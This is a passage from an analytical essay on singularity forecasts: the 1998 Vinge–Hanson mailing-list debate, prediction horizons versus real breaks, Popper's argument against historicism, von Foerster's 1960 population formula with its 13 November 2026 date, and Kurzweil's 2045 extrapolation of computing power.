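However, output still changes suddenly from being flat to growing by 5 a year. A sudden change of rate also counts as a discontinuity, so More's argument rules out only a jump. To avoid the change of rate too, rebuilding would have to start slowly, perhaps because firms wanted to test the design in a few factories first. The argument also weakens if rebuilding speeds up. More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, which would let a superintelligence change physical things much faster.

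Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, expressed the idea of friction mathematically. He wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. The hyperbolic equation X′ = gX² sends X to infinity at a finite date. Subtracting a resistance proportional to X³, for example, gives X′ = gX² − (g/K)X³, where K is a large constant. While X is far below K, the second term is negligible and growth looks hyperbolic. As X approaches K, resistance cancels the growth and X levels off. The resistance removes the infinity, but people might still live through dramatic growth, since X would rise a millionfold if K were a million times today's value.

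### A horizon that moves with the observer

Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, had stopped expecting a single point at which development would break. He noted that every prediction involves an observer who estimates certain quantities for a certain time ahead. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer and allows people to reach it at different times. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how civilisation was developing. But large research organisations, he thought, might come to understand the whole system better than anyone had before.

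This suggests a way to tell a horizon from a break. A supposed break is a fact about the world if everyone finds it at the same date once the records are in, but a fact about the observers if the date depends on who is looking. An earthquake, for example, happens at the same moment for everyone, whatever they knew beforehand.

Chislenko also warned that observers tend to pick whichever quantity is about to peak. They had watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to an explosion in that quantity. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. At that rate, a boy 1.1 metres tall at five would reach 4.4 metres, about the height of a giraffe, at fifteen.

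Vinge agreed with Chislenko about fashions in forecasting, but thought computing deserved special attention because powerful hardware might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. That is a reason to study the hardware trend, but not to expect a break in it.

On the mailing list, Michael Lorrey argued that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because approaching it would increase people's intelligence and let them see further ahead. His argument applies only to people whose minds improve along with the machines. As the machines improved, everyone else would be able to predict less far ahead.

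### Vinge's answer

In his replies, Vinge defended a weaker position than his famous phrases suggest. He reduced it to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim requires a point beyond which the future can't be predicted at all. Vinge called this the mild form of his view and thought it still very credible.

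His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher minds at least in general terms. Over the previous five or ten years he had also found a more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a person is probably a small part of what goes on in the brain, and a superhuman mind might be similar. Its top level might be no deeper than a human's, but it would make decisions with the help of an enormous amount of unconscious processing. To us it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

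He also accepted two of Nielsen's points, that humans and superhumans might live side by side, as humans and bacteria do, and that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach. But he disagreed with Benford about friction, because he expected superhuman minds soon to have their own infrastructure and to depend little on the people left behind. If so, the slow organisations More described would not hold them back for long.

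Vinge still expected a very fast transition, based on his 1993 comparison with natural selection, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. In a post of 7 September, Hanson said that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that timing was now the central issue. Hanson argued that most thoughtful people would accept that the world might become very hard to imagine in a billion years, but Vinge seemed to be saying that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

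Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that produce it do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a large difference, and that their total power was still too small. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double every two years, which would make it 32 times larger after a decade. He wasn't sure that this was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

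On 16 September, Vinge ranked his scenarios, though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff arising from a vast number of small networked processors. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Two slower routes tied for third. In one, computers would amplify human intelligence, and in the other, humanity and its machines would gradually merge into a kind of global organism. He ranked ways the transition might happen but didn't say what would follow it. His two most likely outcomes were close to opposites, so anyone who took the ranking seriously had to prepare for both.

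He also named a new sign that the singularity was probably on its way: programmers would begin to get results from powerful hardware by less predictable, more biological methods. But if they went on engineering software step by step, he would bet on failure. He suggested that in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. About fourteen years later, neural networks, which programmers train instead of writing out their rules, became the dominant approach in AI. Vinge had roughly foreseen this change, though he could not have written the programs himself.

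According to Finney and colleagues, Vinge explained in his last post in the selection, on 19 September, why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He agreed that people who became superhuman would see the change more as a horizon. But people had adapted to the technological horizons of the past, and he expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The word "horizon" also implies that the same person exists on both sides of it. He compared the change to a four-celled embryo developing into a child. Calling the child merely an improved embryo seemed to him to miss how much had changed.

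His example shows how large a change can be, but it doesn't support the case for a break. A child is almost nothing like the embryo it came from, and the embryo could not have foreseen any of the changes. But those changes happen gradually, through months of cell division, with no sudden jump.

### The missing premise

Anyone who takes the opaque wall literally is likely to reason as follows:

1. People today can't foresee what will happen after superhuman minds arrive.
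2. Therefore, the arrival of those minds will be a break in the course of events.

Being unable to predict events beyond a certain date is a limit on what forecasters know, so it doesn't show that the course of events will break at that date. That conclusion requires the further premise that such a break occurs whenever people can't see beyond a date.

Vinge never set out the argument like this. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, he also expects a radical change because the new minds would run simulations much faster. That reason could be right even if the argument above is wrong. But people who say that a singularity must be a break because nobody can see past it are relying on the missing premise, and one example of a smooth process that nobody can predict is enough to refute that premise. All four combinations of smooth or abrupt with predictable or unpredictable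 occur in nature.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | A planet's orbit | The weather a month from now |
| **Abrupt** | Water coming to the boil | The moment of an earthquake |

As Jupiter goes round the Sun, its speed and direction change constantly but never jump. Astronomers can say where it will be on any date this century. Over tens of millions of years, small errors in today's measurements grow until astronomers can no longer say where the planets will be on their orbits, even though the planets still move as smoothly as before.

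The same thing happens to weather forecasts within weeks. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning small differences in its state today grow into large ones later. Suppose a forecaster's temperature readings are wrong by 0.1 degrees, and that errors double every two days. The error is 0.2 degrees after two days, 0.8 after six, 3.2 after ten and 12.8 after fourteen. By then the forecaster can't tell a warm day from a cold one, and could do as well by quoting the average for the time of year.

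The prediction horizon in this example is D × log₂(E/e), where D is the time errors take to double, e is the initial error and E is the largest error that leaves the forecast useful. With D at two days, e at 0.1 degrees and E at 12.8 degrees, the horizon is fourteen days. Better instruments help little. Thermometers ten times as accurate would extend the horizon by less than seven days, and extending it by thirty days would require thermometers about 33,000 times as accurate.

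The temperature rises and falls as smoothly on the fourteenth day as on the thirteenth, and the same laws of physics apply. If the forecaster starts on Tuesday instead of Monday, the forecast horizon moves a day later. Another forecaster with better thermometers can predict the same weather nearly a week further ahead. This example shows that the missing premise, that an unpredictable future means a break, is false.

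The reverse inference also fails, because a break can be easy to predict. Boiling water is an example. If no heat escapes, a one-kilowatt heater warms a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees in about five and a half minutes. The temperature rises by a degree about every four seconds, then stops rising as the water begins to turn into steam, which takes up about 1,600 times as much space. Someone who had only the thermometer readings would expect 101 degrees next, but anyone who has boiled water before can predict the change, though not where the first bubble will form.

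Earthquakes are abrupt and unpredictable. Suppose two plates move past each other at 4 centimetres a year, but friction locks them together along a fault. After a century, the fault is 4 metres behind, and it may slip that far in less than a minute. Geologists can measure the strain as it steadily builds, but they can't tell which day the fault will give way. So an unpredictable future may or may not contain a break, and one has to look at the process itself to find out.

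Vinge's own metaphor supports the same conclusion. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* compares the limit on our knowledge to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which nobody outside can see. The Long Now Foundation distinguishes the event horizon from the singularity. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which light can't escape. The singularity is at the centre, where, in the physicist Stephen Hawking's account, the laws of science break down.

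According to general relativity, a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing unusual on crossing the horizon. There is no surface to hit. In a black hole of about four million times the Sun's mass, like the one at the centre of our galaxy, the difference in gravity between the traveller's head and feet at the horizon is less than a thousandth of the gravity we feel on Earth. A friend watching from outside never sees the traveller cross and can learn nothing about what happens afterwards. The traveller is destroyed only later, at the singularity, within about a minute of crossing the horizon.

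If the comparison holds for human history, the point beyond which we can't see might be an ordinary day for the people living through it. A real break might or might not come later, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

Vinge's early fiction puts its characters in the observer's position. In the stories he collected in *Across Realtime*, as the Long Now Foundation describes them, some people are cut off from time inside devices called "bobbles", and the rest of humanity disappears while they are away. They experience an enormous break between one moment and the next, but they can't tell from this alone whether everyone else vanished in an afternoon or changed gradually over generations.

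### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had given a much more general reason why people can't foresee the future, one that doesn't involve superhuman minds. He was attacking what he called historicism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as the belief that history develops by necessary laws towards a fixed end. Marx's theory was his main example. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

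Popper's reason for the second step was that we can't "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1900 had worked out the details of a discovery due in 1950, people would have known it in 1900. Popper also claimed to have a stricter proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A simple case shows why this might be so. If a machine predicts today whether it will print "yes" or "no" tomorrow, and is wired to print the opposite of its prediction, it will always be wrong, however powerful it is.

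Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't prove that there will be any such knowledge. The objection is sound against a claim of strict logical proof. But the article also accepts that past discoveries constantly surprised people and that future ones probably will too, which is all the argument needs here.

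If Popper is right, the argument applies to every society whose knowledge is growing. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message to the mailing list, points out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. If an unpredictable future meant that a break was coming, this would have been true in 1798, in 1898, and in every year between. The term "turning point" would then apply to every age and would not distinguish ours.

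The same message offers a defence of Vinge, saying that he was worried about being unable even to imagine the possibilities, which is worse than being unable to predict how things would turn out. Benjamin Franklin could not have predicted modern medicine, but he did think of preserving people so that others could revive them later. Perhaps the future beyond the singularity differs from every earlier one because nobody can even imagine it. But nobody in 1798 had the ideas needed to imagine quantum mechanics either, and physicists developed it in the 1920s without any break in history.

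Popper also said that his argument rules out only predictions of events that the growth of knowledge might influence, and that economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire goes further, arguing that someone might foresee a particular part of history even if nobody can foresee its whole course. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Somebody could likewise foresee a superhuman AI without knowing how it would work.

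The argument is also a problem for people who predict dates. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone accuses writers such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil of treating exponential trends as laws of history and presenting their prophecies as science. A trend in technology continues only if people keep making the right discoveries, and according to Popper, nobody can know in advance that they will. On this view, forecasters can extrapolate a trend but can't treat the extrapolation as a law.

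Popper's argument also covered calculating machines, so a superhuman mind would have a prediction horizon of its own. It might predict human affairs very well and still be unable to predict what it would discover next year. Anyone living beyond our horizon would therefore face a future they couldn't foresee, as we do.

### If the horizon suddenly came closer

Defenders of the singularity have a better argument. They can grant that every age has had a limited view of the future, but say that a sudden change in that limit matters. If people could usually predict ten years ahead, and then within a short time could predict only one, something must have caused the change, and a new kind of mind would be a good explanation.

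A sudden loss of predictability can be evidence that something has changed. Suppose someone playing chess online against a familiar opponent guesses about half of the opponent's moves correctly for twenty moves, then gets ten in a row wrong. The player would naturally suspect that someone else, or a computer, has taken over. Suppose they had put the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent, and thought that ten wrong guesses in a row would happen half the time after a takeover but only 5 per cent of the time without one. The probability of a takeover then rises to about 53 per cent.

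It isn't conclusive, because other things can shorten a horizon. In the weather example, if the thermometers deteriorate until the initial error is 1.6 degrees, the horizon shrinks from fourteen days to six, even though the weather hasn't changed. If the atmosphere changes so that errors double every day, the horizon shrinks to seven. The forecaster sees almost the same loss in both cases and has to check the instruments to find out whether the atmosphere has changed. Similarly, forecasts of technology might get worse because of a war, or because companies started keeping their research secret.

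Even when a new mind is the cause, the break may be limited to who makes the decisions. When a computer takes over the chess game, the pieces still move one at a time, under the same rules, from the position the previous player left. The computer will probably win, and the player might count that as a break in the match, but this depends on what the computer does with the position. Similarly, a new kind of mind could make history much harder to predict while economic output, for example, stayed on its old curve for years.

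In Transpolitica, Wood defends a related view. We can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas that we can't now conceive, and he argues that not knowing what those ideas will be is "entirely consistent" with expecting profound change. He is right, but the same ignorance is also consistent with More's surge, so the reason to expect profound change has to come from what such beings could do.

The larger difficulty is that neither Vinge nor his critics had observed a sudden shortening of the horizon. They predicted one because they expected superhuman minds. In the chess example, they would be a player who hasn't yet noticed anything odd but expects to start guessing badly at move twenty, because he believes a computer will take over then. The expected bad guesses follow from that belief, so they can't also be evidence for it. Unpredictability therefore added nothing to the case for a break,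 which in 1998 rested entirely on the reasons for thinking that superhuman minds would come soon and change things fast.

An observed shortening would be different. To look for one, people could collect forecasts that experts made one, five and ten years ahead, over several decades, and check whether the errors at each distance had suddenly grown. Vinge's impression that new ideas were spreading faster was a step in this direction, but he relied only on his own memory. The record would also have to use the same kinds of question throughout, since forecasters who switched from predicting populations to predicting AI would do worse even if the world had become no harder to predict.

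## The 1960 formula that gave the date 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that if the world's population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their paper was about population, not intelligent machines, but others later used the same kind of curve to date a turning point in the world economy.

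### The formula and its data

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve and level off. The 1960 paper suggested that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. If everyone cooperated closely enough, humanity would be like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population might play it better. The growth rate would then rise with the population, which leads to this formula:

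N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and t₀ is the date when N reaches infinity. To find t₀ and the constants K and k, the three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, though they left 1958 itself out of the calculation. They chose the values that made the squared errors as small as possible:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
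- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Since k is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. That gives a billion people with 179 years to go and two billion with about 90 years to go, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

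The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The formula had an error of five and a half years either way, so it could not identify a specific day.

Even so, von Foerster and colleagues were confident about the decade. They claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years, since they were extending the record by only 4 per cent. But that percentage measures time, not population growth. On their curve, population doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the next 69 years. They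 also pointed out that extending the curve backwards gives strange results. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The paper was partly a joke and partly a warning. In its most famous line, it predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To avoid this, the three proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady, which would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Time's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest person to cry extinction and remarked on his "earnest and scholarly equations".

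### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite reason why a larger population might grow faster. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, set out his model as two equations. L is the population, A is the level of technology, and B, c and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1.

A′ = B × L × A

L = c × A^((1−α)/α)

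In the first equation, technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, because more people means more inventors and each invention builds on earlier ones. The second equation describes how technology limits the population. Kremer assumed that income stayed at bare subsistence for most of history, because whenever better tools produced more food, the population grew until income fell back to that level. The constant α determines how quickly the output added by each extra worker falls as the population grows.

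Together, the equations give L′ = B((1−α)/α)L², which is hyperbolic growth. If α is one half, population is proportional to technology. If a population of one billion grows by 0.5 per cent a year, two billion will grow by 1 per cent and four billion by 2 per cent.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to 1 million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in step with the population. The model also fits what happened after rising seas cut regions off from one another. Technology advanced fastest in Eurasia and Africa, which together had the most people, then in the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This evidence doesn't depend on extending a curve into the future, but it comes from only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

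The model depends on both links. If people no longer have more children as they get richer, population will stop growing hyperbolically even if a larger population still produces more ideas.

### Why the date is fragile

The simplest hyperbola is x = C/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which x becomes infinite. Its slope is C/(t* − t)². Dividing the slope by x gives the growth rate, 1/(t* − t), which doesn't depend on the constant C. If growth follows this curve, the date can therefore be calculated from today's growth rate alone. A rate of 2 per cent a year puts the date 50 years away, and a rate of 2.5 per cent puts it 40 years away.

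Half a percentage point thus moves the date by ten years, and by more when growth is slower. A rate of 1 per cent gives 100 years, and 1.5 per cent gives about 67. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Someone applying the rule in 1968 would have expected an infinite population in about 2016, but by 2020 the expected date would have moved to about 2115.

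The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner did a similar calculation in 1975. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018), he found that the population would become infinite 54 years after 1972, which is again 2026. His answer corresponds to a growth rate of 1.85 per cent. A rate of 2 per cent would have given 2022.

The predicted date also depends on the exponent, k. In von Foerster's formula the growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), so the time left is k divided by the growth rate. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) notes that later researchers with more data found values of k between 0.7 and 1. At 2 per cent growth, those values put infinity 35 to 50 years away. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that a curve with an exponent of 2 best fitted world economic output between the years 1 and 1973, which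 would put infinity 100 years away at the same growth rate.

The 1960 paper's error of 5.5 years is small compared with these shifts. Two thousand years of data fix t₀ quite tightly if the population follows the formula, but the error doesn't account for the possibility that the population will stop following it.

### How population left the curve

The table compares the formula's values for the middle of each year with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1999 come from Johansen and Sornette, the 2023 figure from Yakovenko, and the rounded August 2026 figure from the entertainment site TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

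| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth rate on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 | 3.6% |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.06 | 29% |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell behind around 1993. The actual and predicted populations were nearly equal at about that time, so small differences between population estimates can change the year in which the population appears to fall behind.

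The growth rate had fallen below what the formula required much earlier. Population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year between 1960 and 1974, faster than the formula required, but by only about 1.7 per cent a year between 1974 and 1987, when the formula required between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent. Because the population was already above the curve, it stayed there for years after its growth had slowed. This helps to explain why sources date the departure from the curve so differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* puts its beginning within a few years of the 1960 paper, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says that it became evident from the late 1970s.

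The second link in Kremer's model had broken. Roodman writes that for most of history new ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people, but that in the last century or so women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the population boomed because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies let more children live, and parents then had fewer children once they could expect them to survive, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The Argentine broadcaster Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) also cites wider access to education as a reason for the fall in births.

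The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. That is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues had called for, and it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat. The population is still growing, partly because death rates have fallen too.

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, which implies growth of roughly 0.9 per cent a year since 2023. Under the rule for hyperbolas, the population would now reach infinity in about 110 years, which is further off than it was in 1960. Origo reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

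Most of the press coverage in 2026 treated the forecast as a curiosity. Canal 26 got the main point right in August when it called the date the limit of a model, not a countdown. Origo and TVOvermind wrongly described the formula's growth as exponential, since exponential growth never reaches infinity on any date. IBTimes UK noted that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula had come closer to the true population than many demographers' projections. A curve's recent accuracy can mislead, because the growth rate was already falling in those decades while the formula's totals were still close.

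### Later dates for infinity

Researchers have kept fitting hyperbolas to historical data and have mostly got later dates. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gives about 2040. Johansen and Sornette, then physicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, put it at 2052, give or take ten years.

Their simplest curve gave 2078. They then added oscillations that become faster as the date approaches, like those they had found in stock prices before crashes. The new curve fitted the population record much better and gave 2056, though a second solution gave 2079. To test how firm the date was, they repeated the calculation with some figures removed. Removing the earliest figures made little difference, but removing the latest changed the date a great deal.

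| Last year of data | Date of infinity | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 63 |

Over three decades, the predicted date moved 28 years later, so it remained about as far in the future as before. The range of 2052 ± 10 covers all these results except the first, which they set aside as a significant discrepancy. Their best fit to the Dow Jones share index supported this range, giving 2053. But they accepted five fits to that index as reasonable, with dates from 2007 to 2067. The two with the earliest dates, 2007 and 2009, fitted less well, and both years have passed without a singularity.

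In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to give the range of dates a better statistical basis. He studied the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but random shocks constantly push it up or down, so a plague might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He ran the model many times to produce alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output exploded by 3000 BCE, and in some others it had still not exploded by 5000 CE.

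When Roodman started his simulations from the 2019 economy, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure holds only if the model is right, and Roodman says his simulations leave out uncertainty about its structure.

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking whether the next figure was surprising. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated histories, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, the surprises should not cluster like this. Growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts in the decades leading up to its projected date.

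The same model gives very different dates when applied to other records. For population, Roodman found a median date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. For output per person, the fit was so poor that the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE.

There is also a dispute about whether economic history is hyperbolic or growth rose in separate steps. In a comment on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that the exact exponent matters little, because if the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power B, any B above zero leads to infinity. But B has a large effect on the date. Without shocks, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. At 2 per cent growth, B = 1 gives 50 years, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 gives 91.

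### Infinity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette wrote that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition", so they did not expect infinitely many people. They compared the date to the point at which a material changes phase, as when water freezes.

They used a coin spinning on a table to show how the infinity disappears in practice. As the coin settles, it rattles faster and faster, and in the ideal equations it turns infinitely many times before coming to rest. On a real table, friction takes over near the end and the coin stops abruptly. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their date, a gap equal to 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition.

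This reading explains why growth never reaches infinity, but it removes most of the forecast's content. Faster growth counts as the approach to the transition and slower growth as the transition, so neither could disprove the theory. The date also loses its importance, since the change may come 80 years early. The forecast still implies a deadline, because anything real that follows a hyperbola must leave it before the curve reaches infinity. Population left von Foerster's curve about half a century before 2026.

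Knowing the deadline doesn't tell us what comes next, and the forecasters' guesses varied widely. Johansen and Sornette imagined a severe recession, a gentler, knowledge-based economy, and a new burst of growth if people settled other planets. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that human history is unstable and might lead to explosive growth, most plausibly through AI, or to a collapse. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed.

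*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), which appeared in the month of the doomsday date, gives another reason to distrust the curve near its end. It derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a different law of growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population and K measures how strongly population speeds up its own growth. When Ky is small, e^(Ky) is close to 1 + Ky, and substituting 1 + Ky produces the hyperbola. At Ky = 0.1 the two values are 1.105 and 1.1, but at Ky = 3 they are about 20 and 4. Ky grows without limit as the hyperbola approaches its final date, so the approximation fails there. If the curve is an approximation of this kind, it can describe centuries of growth well and still be useless for predicting that date.

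Yakovenko is more specific than the others about the new regime. He plotted 1 divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. The line fits well from about 1800 to 2000 and would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030. In earlier millennia growth followed a much slower curve, and after 2000 the points bend away from zero. Yakovenko suggests that growth can't keep speeding up once its timescale is as short as a human life, and he replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The figure of 8.3 billion for August 2026 is already higher than that peak, though he used World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' numbers.

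## Kurzweil's date of 2045, read from a smooth curve

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045. Unlike von Foerster's formula for population, the curve of computing power that Kurzweil extends never reaches infinity. He chose a level of computing power that he thought would transform human life and calculated when the curve would reach it. The 2045 date therefore depends on which level he chose and how steeply the curve rises.

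### From a law to a date

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and success attracts money, which speeds up the work further. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

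His model of this process reduces to two equations. In them, V is the computing power a dollar buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, W′ is the rate at which that knowledge grows, N is spending on computing, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

V = C₁ × W

W′ = C₂ × N × V

If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumed that spending also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise exponentially too. This "double exponential" grows faster than an ordinary exponential but is finite on every date. The formula he fitted to his data gives 10^(6 × 3.4^T − 11) calculations per second for $1,000, where T is the number of centuries since 1900.

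The model avoids an infinity because its first equation makes computing power (V) proportional to knowledge (W). *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, calls this assumption conservative, since separate inventions multiply one another's effects. If V were instead proportional to W^1.1, the model would reach infinity at a finite date, as the population formulas do.

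To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

The date of 2045 comes from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which uses rounder numbers. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument:

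1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers will then match all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

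Kurzweil did not place the singularity in the early 2030s, because he thought intelligence would not yet have expanded enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why exceeding all human brains a billionfold would cause a profound disruption but matching them would not. The billionfold figure might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI also depended on software. He expected researchers to develop it by studying how the brain works, and noted that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. He thought this would let a computer, by 2029, pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages. AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

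### How far the date moves

Kurzweil said in 2001 that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power was wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would move by relatively few years. If computing power doubles every D years, an error by a factor of F moves the date by D × log₂(F) years. With yearly doubling, a thousandfold error moves it by about ten years, since ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024. In 2006 he estimated that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundredfold range that moves the date by less than seven years at the same doubling rate.

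The same arithmetic applies to the choice of threshold, where the range is much wider. Thirty doublings separate matching all human brains from exceeding them a billionfold. To fit them between 2032 and 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every five months. (Kurzweil also gave a more generous figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁹ calculations per second from each year's new computers, which would allow about eight months.)

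Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicted. The formula implies a rise of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the amount was doubling about every sixteen months. By that measure progress was only about four years behind, but the formula also requires doubling times to keep shrinking.

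The table shows when each year's new computers would pass higher thresholds at three constant rates of growth, assuming they match all human brains in 2032.

| Power of a year's new computers, compared with all human brains | Doubling every 5.2 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2042 | 2045 |
| A million times | 2041 | 2052 | 2059 |
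| A billion times | 2045 | 2062 | 2072 |

Companies could make up some of the difference by spending more. But a thousandfold increase from a trillion dollars a year would take roughly ten times the world's annual output.

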